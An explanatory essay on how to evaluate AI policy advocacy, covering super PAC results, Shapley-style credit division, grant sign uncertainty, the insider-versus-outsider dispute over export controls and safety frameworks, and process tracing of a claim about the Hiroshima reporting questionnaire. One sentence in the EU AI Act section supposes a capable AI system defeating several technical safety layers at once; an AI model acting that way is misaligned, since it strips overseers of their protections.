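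The result also did little to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress. Stan points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. If Lasher votes on AI much as Bores would have, Leading the Future spent over $8 million with almost no effect on how that seat's holder votes on AI.

The network also lost support. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after many of the company's employees objected, and the network's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

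The tallies show none of this. Leading the Future's 41 wins are candidates it supported, so they don't include its most expensive success, the defeat of Bores. His defeat is presumably one of Public First's seven losses, where it counts the same as the defeat of a candidate who cost a fraction as much.

### Wins above expectation

A fairer score would compare the number of wins with the number that forecasters expected. To get it, one adds up each candidate's chance of winning beforehand and subtracts the sum from the actual number of wins:

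wins above expectation = wins − (sum of the chances of winning)

Suppose that 42 of Leading the Future's candidates had a 98% chance and the other six had a 50% chance. Suppose also that five of Public First's candidates had a 98% chance and the other twelve had a 30% chance. These odds are invented. With the wins reported so far, they give:

| | Won | Success rate | Expected wins | Wins above expectation |
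|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of 48 | 85% | 44.2 | −3.2 |
| Public First | 10 of 17 | 59% | 8.5 | +1.5 |

Leading the Future now has the worse score despite its better success rate, but that ranking depends on the assumed odds. If only 30 of its candidates were safe and every contested candidate on both sides had a 50% chance, Leading the Future would be 2.6 wins above expectation and Public First 0.9 below.

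Luck matters too. With the odds in the table, chance alone would typically move Public First's total by about 1.6 wins in either direction:

√(5 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 12 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 1.6

A result of 1.5 above expectation is therefore quite ordinary for a group that had no effect. The formula also treats the races as independent, but a national swing moves many of them together, which makes results far from expectation more common.

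Forecasters rate general election races on a scale such as toss-up, lean, likely and solid, and one can get real odds by checking how often candidates with each rating have won. The AI groups spent most of their money on primaries, where the odds are less reliable because there are fewer polls and the candidates belong to the same party.

The date of the odds also matters. According to NDTV Profit, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won her primary in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. By November she was a safe candidate in a strongly Democratic district. An evaluator who used the November odds would give Public First almost no credit for her election, although its money could have made a difference in the primary. The odds should date from before the group spent anything, but they must then also account for its opponents' later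 spending.

A group's candidates can win more often than good forecasts predict even if the group changes no votes, because it may be better than the forecasters at spotting strong candidates early. The extra wins would then reflect its skill at forecasting. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican House primary by 30 points after a pro-AI super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that he couldn't compete with that kind of money. But a 30-point loss would also be expected if his opponent had been far ahead all along.

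### Bills that nobody introduces

Leading the Future had aims beyond winning seats. According to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, pro-AI super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. They were copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge describes the model as raising a huge fund, spending it against candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to possible allies in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers out of taking up AI safety.

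Suppose twenty state legislators were planning AI bills, and five dropped their plans after watching what happened to Bores. Those five bills would not appear in any record of defeated bills, and the legislators would have no reason to explain their decisions. The group's only visible result would be one primary in Manhattan, where it would appear to have spent a lot of money to replace one Democrat with another.

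If a group's threat to spend against politicians deters all of them, the group never has to carry it out, so the group with the most power to deter may spend the least. Leading the Future's spending against Bores could only have deterred other people, because New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and the group didn't launch until August.

An unseen effect is also easy to claim. Any group that opposes regulation can say it frightened off dozens of bills, just as an insider group can claim successes that it can't discuss. There are also reasons to doubt that the fear lasted in this case. Other lawmakers could see from Public First's $15 million that a target might get a lot of help. Two candidates who had written state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in Congress with Public First's support. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President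 Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would now fear voters much more than pro-AI money.

An evaluator could look for the missing bills by asking legislators' staff in confidence which drafts they shelved and when, and by checking whether lawmakers who announced AI bills before June 2026 went on to introduce them. A sudden drop in AI bills, with no similar drop in other technology bills, would be some evidence of deterrence, though fear of the industry's money would be only one possible explanation.

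An AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election. Opponents of regulation therefore need to deter only 41 of the 100 senators from supporting one, and those senators can withhold their support without casting a vote or giving a speech that anyone could count.

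## Did the group cause the change, and did the change help?

When officials adopt a new policy, several groups have usually worked for it. Each can tell its donors that it helped, and all of them may be right. But the credit they claim can add up to far more than the whole change, or to none of it. Even clear evidence that a group caused a change doesn't show that the change did any good.

### Credit that doesn't add up

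Suppose a legislature will pass an AI bill if at least two advocacy groups support it, and three do. The bill would still pass if any one group withdrew its support, so individually none of them had any influence, even though there would have been no bill if all three had withdrawn.

If only two groups support a bill and it would fail without both of them, each can truthfully claim full credit for passing it. A donor who funded both groups and added up the bills claimed in their annual reports would count two bills when only one had passed.

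Each counterfactual removes only one group, so the answers for several groups may not add up to the total, even when the arithmetic is correct.

The best-known way to divide a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s. Picture the groups joining the campaign one at a time, and credit the bill to the group whose arrival makes it pass. Then do the same for every order in which they could have joined, and take the average. If there are three groups and the bill needs two, the second to arrive always gets the credit. There are six possible orders, and each group comes second in two of them:

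2 / 6 = 1/3

If there are only two groups, each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets a half. Either way, the shares add up to one bill.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never makes a difference gets nothing, and credit for two separate results can be added together. It averages the difference each contributor makes across all joining orders, giving every order the same weight, including orders that could never have happened.

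The method also needs more guesswork than an ordinary counterfactual. With three groups, the evaluator needs an outcome for each of the eight combinations of groups that might have acted, only one of which happened. With ten groups, there are 1,024 combinations.

The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If a bill needs a think tank's draft and a campaign's pressure, the think tank and the campaign each get half the credit. If the evaluator instead lists the think tank's lawyer, economist and lobbyist separately, and all three are indispensable, the campaign's share of the credit for the same bill falls to a quarter.

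Other rules divide the credit differently. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each person came to being decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an 11–0 vote, in which five voters would have to switch before any of the others became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6, which is one divided by the five switches plus one. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

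| | Effect if one supporter is removed | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, two needed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two groups, two needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Shapley shares for the two votes divide the credit among the winning voters only. All three columns describe the same events, so a group that claims a share of the credit for a law should say how it calculated that share.

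A fair share of past credit isn't always a good guide to what to fund next. Say two funders have $1 million each. They can pay for a joint campaign that needs both their money and would produce 14 units of benefit, or each can pay for a separate project that would produce 9. If each expects the other to join the campaign and counts the whole result as its own, both will choose the campaign and produce 14 units in total instead of 18. If each counts only half the campaign's result, or 7 units, both will choose the separate projects. But if one funder has already paid for the campaign and can't get its money back, the other should join, because its million will then add 14 units instead of 9.

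### Public pressure and private advice

Credit for much of the work on AI has to be divided in this way between insiders and outsiders. When CeSIA's co-founder Charbel-Raphael credited insiders with certain results, a colleague objected that outside pressure may have made those results possible. Charbel-Raphael partly agreed. He wrote that serious coverage of AI risk in the English-language press had opened many doors, but "someone still had to walk through them".

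Here is how both could deserve credit, with invented numbers. A law has a 10% chance of passing if nobody does anything, 30% with a public campaign alone, 15% with a private adviser alone and 60% with both. Without the campaign the chance would fall from 60% to 15%, so the campaign can claim 45 percentage points. The adviser can claim 30 by the same reasoning. That makes 75 points, but together they raised the chance by only 50. The Shapley value averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

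campaign: (20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5

adviser: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5

The split of credit depends a lot on who was easy to replace. If a law needs a public campaign and one private adviser, and either of two advisers could have done the job, the campaign gets two thirds of the credit and each adviser gets a sixth. If instead either of two campaigns could have supplied the pressure and only one adviser had access, the adviser gets two thirds. Akash, a newcomer, got dozens of meetings in Washington in 2023, so that kind of access was apparently easy to replace, but access to the few people who matter in the French executive may not be.

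In real cases, we don't have the numbers given in the example. A commenter on *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, a forum post about the political deal of December 2023, acknowledged that the impact of any single public campaign is difficult to know, but still thought that many readers would achieve more through advocacy than through research. That is a reasonable hunch, but the uncertainty also leaves room for the view that they would achieve more through research.

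In a debate in late 2023, several people credited the AI safety community with most of that year's policy gains. One participant suggested looking at China, where worries about extinction had less influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before such worries were widespread. So governments would probably have regulated AI anyway, and safety groups can more plausibly claim credit for particular provisions than for regulation as a whole. The participant thought the community had influenced parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order.

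China is an imperfect comparison, though. Another contribution to the debate cited white papers from Chinese standards bodies in 2018 and 2019 that already discussed self-improving AI and threats to human safety.

### What CeSIA may claim

The reader from French AI circles who worried about poor private work also doubted that CeSIA's actions had led to the successes Charbel-Raphael partly credited to it. The reader urged him to give more weight to his own admission that he didn't really know.

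Charbel-Raphael answered that he had claimed only four results for CeSIA: specific changes to the Hiroshima questionnaire, the section on AI behaviour in UNESCO's draft, a video with the French news YouTuber Hugo Décrypte, and the opinion poll on red lines. But he conceded that his post could flatter CeSIA, because it opened with a long list of major developments and then said that CeSIA had taken part in some of them. He then added the sentence saying that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority. The reader said this resolved most of the worry.

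CeSIA's four remaining claims differ in strength. There is little reason to doubt that it worked on the poll and the video, but neither is a decision by an official. The UNESCO section and the Hiroshima questions are closer to influence, because they changed documents that other institutions control. Whistleblower protection was already a familiar demand, so someone else might well have suggested the Hiroshima question about it. CeSIA's claim about the UNESCO section is more convincing, because the other drafters had apparently overlooked the behaviour of AI systems.

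### When success might do harm

Dividing the credit for a law is only worthwhile if the law did some good. In his 2020 post on AI governance grants, Muehlhauser wrote that his team was often unsure whether reaching a goal would be "good or bad for society, in the long run". Stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might bring economic growth that makes politics more cooperative, but it might leave less time to make AI safe. He calls this sign uncertainty, because the effect could be positive or negative.

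A footnote to the post gives an example. A $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit:

0.40 × 100 = 40

That's one unit for every $25,000. Now move 15 of those 40 percentage points from great benefit to equally great harm:

0.25 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 10

The grant is still more likely to help than to harm, but it has lost three quarters of its value, and each unit costs $100,000.

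Muehlhauser's own second case is milder. He keeps the 40% chance of +100 and takes the harm out of the chance that nothing happens. The grant now has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 20% chance of −100 and a 40% chance of +100:

0.40 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 20

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is worth half as much as the first. It has a 60% chance of influencing policy, compared with 40% for the first, so an evaluator who scored the grants by how often they influenced policy would prefer the worse one.

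A funder like this one also requires a certain amount of benefit per dollar, so it may turn down a grant that would probably do some good. Hits-based giving can succeed even when many grants achieve nothing, but not when nearly as many do harm. Muehlhauser encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical alignment research, though it could arise there too.

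Coefficient Giving responded partly by funding work that looked useful however these questions turned out. According to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it supported academic research, institutions that would study policy responses, and training for people entering the field. It funded many grantees who disagreed about the risks and the remedies, and saw this as a strength. This approach is sensible under uncertainty, but it makes the funder's record harder to judge. A funder whose grantees back different policies will often have supported the one that turns out well, so an evaluator has to count what the other grantees did too.

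Uncertainty about whether a law helped or did harm also affects how groups should describe their successes. A group that claims a third of the credit for a law should accept a third of the responsibility if the law does harm. Whether it also deserves blame depends on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew. If a group had good reason to think there was a 20% chance that it would be fully responsible for some harm and an 80% chance that it would bear no responsibility, its blame is 0.2. That figure stays the same whether or not the harm happens, so an evaluator can use it to judge a decision before the result is known.

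### The dispute over behind-the-scenes work

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his username on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser again discussed what AI policy work had achieved. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's message that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Muehlhauser wanted people who believed this to argue it loudly and repeatedly, because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths.

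Most concrete progress on the worst risks, he wrote, had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. His examples, which he introduced with "arguably", were:

- the network of government AI safety institutes
- the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act
- AI companies' responsible scaling policies
- export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment
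- some technical safety research

He also noted that writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people years earlier, so outsiders may deserve some of the credit for insiders' work.

Habryka of LessWrong replied that his best guess was that these efforts had done more harm than good, though he stressed that he wasn't confident. He thought secrecy was part of the reason, since people had often worked where they couldn't talk about their real motives. He criticised the export controls, the scaling policies and the AI Act, but not the safety institutes. He also criticised Biden's executive order, which Muehlhauser hadn't listed.

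Muehlhauser and Habryka did agree that a lack of political will was the main obstacle, and Habryka accepted that somebody has to do the unglamorous work of putting policies into practice. But he thought that insiders who push ahead without public support for their real concern tend to attach it to more fashionable ones, and that this backfires when the political mood changes. Neither was a neutral judge, since Muehlhauser worked for a funder of insider work and Habryka had long argued against secrecy.

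The combined effect of several policies is harder to judge than the effect of each one. Suppose the four policies Habryka criticised were equally important, and each independently had a 60% chance of having done good and a 40% chance of having done the same amount of harm. The total effect would then have a 48% chance of being positive, a 35% chance of being zero and an 18% chance of being negative (figures are rounded). If one policy instead mattered more than the other three combined, the total would be negative whenever that policy did harm, so the chance of a negative total would rise to 40%. Export controls could easily be that policy, since they affect which country has the computing power to train the most advanced models.

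### Export controls

The United States first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Habryka thought the controls were helping to drive an arms race between the two countries. A more common criticism is that they failed to achieve their own goals. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that shortages pushed Chinese companies to develop their own technology and to do more with less computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 without the restricted chips.

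Two experts quoted in that article were more cautious. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that the most advanced models need both efficiency and raw computing power, and that one can't replace the other. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security expected China to remain a fast follower as long as America keeps its lead in computing power.

Chris McGuire made a stronger case for the controls in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025. The best chip from the Chinese company Huawei was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's H100, and he read Huawei's plans up to 2028 as a sign that the company had stalled. McGuire had worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, which introduced the controls, so he had a reason to think well of them.

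All this evidence came from controls that leaked badly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to chips supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese models had been only about six months behind American ones. That gap doesn't show what strict controls would do, and nobody knows how large it would have been without controls.

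In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed much of the remote-access route by requiring licences for data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Early reports suggest that this hurts Chinese developers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next model, expected in November, could slip into 2027. Moonshot's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas computing power. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones.

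These are forecasts, some from unnamed sources, and as with a bill that has several supporters, it is hard to separate the causes. American companies were also stopping Chinese developers from using their models' outputs to train rival systems, a method known as distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin's outlet that the action against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on computing would affect the huge training runs for new flagship models. If he is right, delays to flagship models will be better evidence about the controls than delays to updates.

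Even if the controls slow China's progress now, they may make it more independent in the long run. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, it will suggest that Chinese chips can train frontier models. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* and in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expect the restrictions to speed up the shift to Chinese chips.

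None of this answers Habryka's complaint, because an arms race depends on what the two governments intend as well as on how many chips they have. China's "Made in China 2025" plan made chips a national priority in 2015, so some of the race would have happened anyway. China's commerce ministry attacked the November rule as an abuse of export controls, which shows that it was angry but not that China changed how fast it wants to go. One could look for such a change by comparing China's AI spending and willingness to negotiate before and after October 2022, though other things changed over that period too.

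People could agree on the facts, such as how much the controls slowed Chinese companies and whether they sped up the race, and still disagree about whether the controls helped, because they wanted them for different reasons. An official who wants America to stay ahead would count a nine-month lead as a success, while someone who fears losing control of AI would say the lead helps only if American companies use some of it to be more careful.

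It is also unclear who deserves credit for the latest rule. It came shortly after a scandal at Nvidia drew attention to Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. A think tank that had long urged the government to close this loophole may have had a useful proposal ready, but it can't claim to have created the opportunity to act on it.

### Company safety frameworks

Habryka called the companies' scaling policies largely ineffectual and thought they had delayed regulation that wouldn't rely on AI companies to supervise themselves. The evidence that the policies were ineffectual is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards from its policy because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The policy seems to have affected at least that release, although a company with the same worry might have added safeguards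 without a written policy. But Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, the promise that could have set it back the most.

The charge of delay is harder to support. An example of a strict law that politicians were close to passing, then put aside because companies had made promises, would support it, but Habryka didn't name one. California's SB 1047 came close to being an example in 2024. The leading companies had already made such promises, but Governor Newsom's veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. The promises could still have made politicians feel less urgency long before any bill reached a vote.

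California then passed SB 53, its narrower transparency law. Defenders can say that the voluntary policies gave legislators something workable to turn into law. Habryka could answer that this is the kind of regulation he had in mind, because the companies still write their own safety plans. Both sides can agree on every fact about SB 53 and still disagree about its value. People who saw the voluntary policies as preparation for law count it as progress, but people who wanted firm outside limits on AI companies still don't have them.

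### The EU AI Act

The two men were judging slightly different things. Muehlhauser praised the draft code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the act. Habryka said, without giving reasons, that the act as a whole seemed very bad, but he acknowledged that the effect of helping to draft it was much harder to estimate.

An adviser who improved part of a law should be judged against the same law without that improvement. If an act would have done 50 units of harm with a weak code and does 40 with a better one, improving the code did 10 units of good, even though the act is still harmful. Improving the code can also do harm if it makes a harmful act easier to defend.

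The act has gaps that matter for the worst risks. Charbel-Raphael, who worked on the code, points out that the act doesn't cover military uses or AI that companies use only internally. He gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was outside the act's scope because Anthropic had not put it on the European market. He answers people who find the act too weak by arguing that many imperfect layers of protection can together provide good protection, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. He concedes that a sufficiently capable AI system might defeat several technical layers at once, but expects audits, liability and limits on deployment to fail for more varied reasons.

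Whether companies have changed their testing because of the code is a factual question that regulators should gradually be able to answer. But the act was always about more than catastrophe. When the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, it was a big loss for someone who wanted protection from unfair hiring software but a very small one for someone who cares only about extinction.

### The 2023 executive order

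Habryka was least sure about Biden's executive order. He thought it did a lot of good but had become a major cause of political division over AI risk, because it grouped near-term harms and extinction together. He expected people worried about extinction to regret it overall.

The Republican Party's 2024 platform provides some support for this. It promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. But Trump revoked the order along with nearly 80 other Biden-era orders and memoranda, and he might have revoked any large AI policy Biden had signed, so the revocation alone isn't much evidence that the order's contents caused the division.

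The division also looks less deep than one might have expected in early 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so nearly every Republican senator voted to let states keep regulating. Some were defending states' rights or child safety rules, and few were thinking about extinction. In November 2026, according to Global Times, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said he expected bipartisan support for chip export legislation. Republicans can evidently support some controls on AI, though this doesn't show how they feel about the risk of losing control of it.

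To test Habryka's claim, a researcher could compare what Republican politicians said about catastrophic AI risk before and after October 2023, and check whether those who turned against the issue mentioned the order. Even if the answer were clear, people would still disagree about whether the order was a success, because its sections on discrimination, workers and privacy were included at other people's request. Those people wanted the order to cover this mix of issues, and would have considered a shorter one about catastrophic risks alone a failure.

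## Which methods of evaluation work better?

Evaluators can't settle disputes like the one over the 2023 executive order, because people wanted different things from it. They can do more to find out whether a group changed a decision, but they disagree about how formal their methods should be.

### Trained judgement

Teles and Schmitt think the evaluator matters more than the method. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst. The analyst reads official reports knowing that they leave things out, and talks to insiders, having learned which ones to trust. No single source is reliable, but someone who knows the country well can combine them.

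They would also have funders judge organisations over many years rather than individual campaigns, because a campaign's result depends so much on luck. Funders would look at how well an organisation reads politics, keeps talented people and changes tactics when its opponents do. Many conservative American foundations worked this way. Their staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote instead of asking for metrics and long reports.

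An evaluator who knows an organisation well can also notice benefits that don't appear in its results. The magazine The American Prospect regularly lost young staff to more prominent employers. These departures would look bad in a table of staff turnover, but they supplied the wider movement with trained people.

Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders judge their grants as a whole portfolio. This is sound in principle, but successes are so rare that even a large portfolio may contain too few to separate skill from luck. They also want evaluators to learn a group's reputation among its peers, which they consider probably the most important thing to know and the hardest to find out. In a field as small as AI policy, many of those peers are either rivals for the same grants, who may be too harsh, or friends, who may be too generous.

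Professional evaluators objected to the article in comments in Stanford Social Innovation Review in May 2011. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation pointed out that it had not cited a decade of work on this problem. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who caused a change, but he thought they could still help a group discover which of its assumptions were wrong.

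Teles and Schmitt replied that some of the new tools hid the evaluator's judgement without removing it. One tool listed 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts, and evaluators could choose freely among them. That choice already relies on judgement, and Teles and Schmitt wanted evaluators to admit it. They also thought the tools took too little account of a campaign's opponents.

Teles and Schmitt still held much the same view in a later interview with Firetail, *A shield not a sword*. Teles compared advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers every day. An advocate needs to have a bullet ready, but when it fires is mostly chance, so people read too much into victories. He wanted groups to measure whatever helps them improve, but worried that measurement turns into an audit once a donor looks at the figures. Schmitt advised evaluating things you really want to know, since so much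 evaluation only justifies what people already think. Firetail is a consultancy that bases its own evaluations on their article, so it was a friendly interviewer.

Jackson (2014) takes nearly the opposite view in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, arguing that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work. Jackson's example is a five-year evaluation of a programme that helped Tanzanian business associations lobby their government. The evaluators repeated the same interviews and business surveys over time, which let the funder compare how skilfully the associations worked and see signs of progress it would otherwise have missed. But evidence that an association lobbied skilfully doesn't establish that it influenced the government, which might have acted anyway.

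The main weakness of trained judgement is that outsiders can't check it. A donor who hears that an experienced evaluator admires a group has to trust the evaluator, who may share friends with the group. More formal methods help even if they involve just as much judgement, because the evaluator has to write down each step and a reader can point out any that are wrong.

### Four tests for a claim

Process tracing is a formal method for judging what caused a single event. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if a claim of influence is true, and what should exist if a rival explanation is true, then looks for both. In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test, which differ in how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false.

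- **Straw in the wind.** The evidence is only slightly more likely if the claim is true. For example, the group had campaigned for the policy.
- **Hoop.** A true claim almost has to pass this test, but many false ones pass too. For example, the group contacted the official before the decision and not after it.
- **Smoking gun.** The evidence is often missing even when the claim is true, but it almost never exists when the claim is false. For example, an official emails a colleague to say that a paragraph came from the group.
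- **Doubly decisive.** A true claim almost always passes and a false one almost always fails. For example, a complete file records who proposed each change to a text.

With invented probabilities, here is what each test does to someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
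|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 66% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Groups look for smoking guns because finding one helps them so much. An evaluator with little time should often start with hoop tests, which are usually easy to check and can rule out a false claim in an afternoon.

### Who added the threshold question?

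CeSIA's claim about the Hiroshima AI Process is a good one to test because much of the evidence is public. The process began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency. Its reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Charbel says CeSIA added questions to the questionnaire on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable.

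If CeSIA added the threshold question, it must appear in a later version of the framework and be missing from an earlier one. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (February 2025), included a question on how organisations classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but none about thresholds. The second, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* (28 May 2026), includes a question (1A) on how an organisation defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". So the claim passes this hoop test.

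Charbel described the question in almost the same terms as the OECD, but this similarity is a straw in the wind rather than a smoking gun. Charbel's post came out after version 2.0, so anyone could have copied the wording by then. There is also an older source for the wording. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and the OECD's footnote to question 1A refers to the Seoul commitments. Somebody at the OECD could have written the question by combining the Seoul sentence with the word "unreasonable" from version 1, without hearing from CeSIA.

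Other parts of version 2.0 make this rival explanation more plausible. The OECD took an item about testing AI in different languages from a set of commitments made in New Delhi, which it cited in a note. If its drafters were searching international commitments for questions to ask, they would probably have found Seoul's on their own.

Another outside group besides CeSIA also recommended changes. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of company reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework. Their review came out in January, two months before the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page invited organisations to try the new version.

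The officials' account doesn't settle the matter. The OECD (2026) says that it refined version 2.0 through a pilot with organisations from seven countries and with input from "individual experts", whom it doesn't name and who could include CeSIA's staff. Its press release presents the revision mainly as a way to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized companies. But an international body has little reason to credit one French non-profit for one question, so the lack of credit is weak evidence against the claim.

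Based on the numbers in the table, someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true would now give it about two thirds. An evaluator would need the drafts to be much surer either way. If the threshold question was already in a draft before CeSIA first commented, the claim fails. A dated comment from CeSIA proposing the question, followed by the first draft to contain it, would be a smoking gun. The full set of drafts and comments would be close to doubly decisive, because it would also show whether anyone else had proposed the question earlier.

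Even that would show only that CeSIA proposed the question. CeSIA had influence only if the OECD would otherwise have left the question out, and the Seoul commitments are a reason to doubt that it would have. An evaluator could ask the drafters whether they had planned to cover those commitments anyway.

The claim about whistleblowers needs a separate check. Neither version 1 nor version 2.0's section on identifying risks has a question about them, so an evaluator would have to find the question in one of the later sections. If it isn't there, this half of the claim fails the hoop test, unless somebody removed the question after CeSIA had it added.

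An evaluator could estimate impact by looking at what companies do with the questions. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have reports dated 2 October 2026 on the OECD site, so an evaluator can compare what they write about thresholds with what they had already published. If a company only repeats its existing policy, the question has made that policy easier to find but hasn't changed it. The OECD doesn't verify the answers. The question probably matters very little for some participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

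### Was the group part of the cause?

Process tracing works best on a narrow claim like this one. For a campaign with many participants, evaluators often use contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed. They assess whether a group was a credible part of the explanation, without trying to show that it was the only cause. They set out the group's theory of change, collect evidence for each step, and write up the account, noting its weakest points. They then look for more evidence on those points, consider other explanations for the result, and revise the account.

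Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, recommend judging groups by whether they contributed to a result, partly because this helps the campaigns themselves. If a funder will reward only one member of a coalition for a victory, every member has a reason to claim it, and the coalition may break up. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen's example is 14 Californian groups that campaign for healthier food and more exercise, sometimes separately and sometimes under a common name. When the groups act together, none can claim the result alone, but all can say they contributed.

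Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce combined contribution claims with process tracing in *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for Impact Evaluation* (2017). They applied it to a campaign for free health care in Ghana. In 2011 Oxfam and several Ghanaian groups argued in a report that the national health insurance scheme might cover as few as 18% of the population. The authority running the scheme claimed about two thirds. It rejected the report but later changed how it counted members, and its figure fell to 34%. The evaluation supported the claim that the campaign had contributed to this change.

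That is a fairly convincing case, since the report criticized one figure and the authority then corrected it. But the campaign's aim was better health care, which a more accurate figure doesn't by itself provide. "Contributed" can also be a very weak claim, since a group can contribute to a bill that would have passed without its help. So a contribution analysis ought to estimate how different the result would have been without the group, even if only as a rough range.

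### Starting from the result

In outcome harvesting, an evaluator collects changes that have already happened and then asks how a group contributed to each, rather than checking whether the group met its targets. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, who developed the method with colleagues, wanted every change written up as a specific statement of who did what differently, when and where, so that independent people could confirm or deny it. The method suits policy work well because a group that changes its plans halfway through may achieve something valuable that was never among its targets.

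CeSIA's list of four results is a small example of outcome harvesting. A claim such as "UNESCO's working group added a section on how AI systems behave" would qualify, because members of the working group could say whether it's true. "We shaped the debate on red lines" would be too vague to qualify.

The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, an American watchdog group, did something similar on a large scale. It recorded policy victories by advocacy and community groups in 13 states over five-year periods. According to Lisa Ranghelli, who directed the project, it checked with policymakers, other groups and the media what part the groups had played. Its summary report, *Leveraging Limited Dollars* (2012), put the benefits of 110 groups' victories at $26.6 billion, or $115 for every dollar donors had given the groups.

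The $115 is much less certain than the list of victories. It compares the groups' funding with the whole value of changes that many other people also helped to bring about. If the groups deserve a tenth of the credit, the return falls to $11.50, and if most of the changes would have happened anyway, it falls further.

Outcome harvesting records only results that occurred, so it can't show how often a group fails. Two groups may each have five confirmed results, one from six attempts and the other from sixty. Before collecting any results, the evaluator should get a list of everything the group tried, preferably from plans and grant applications written at the time.

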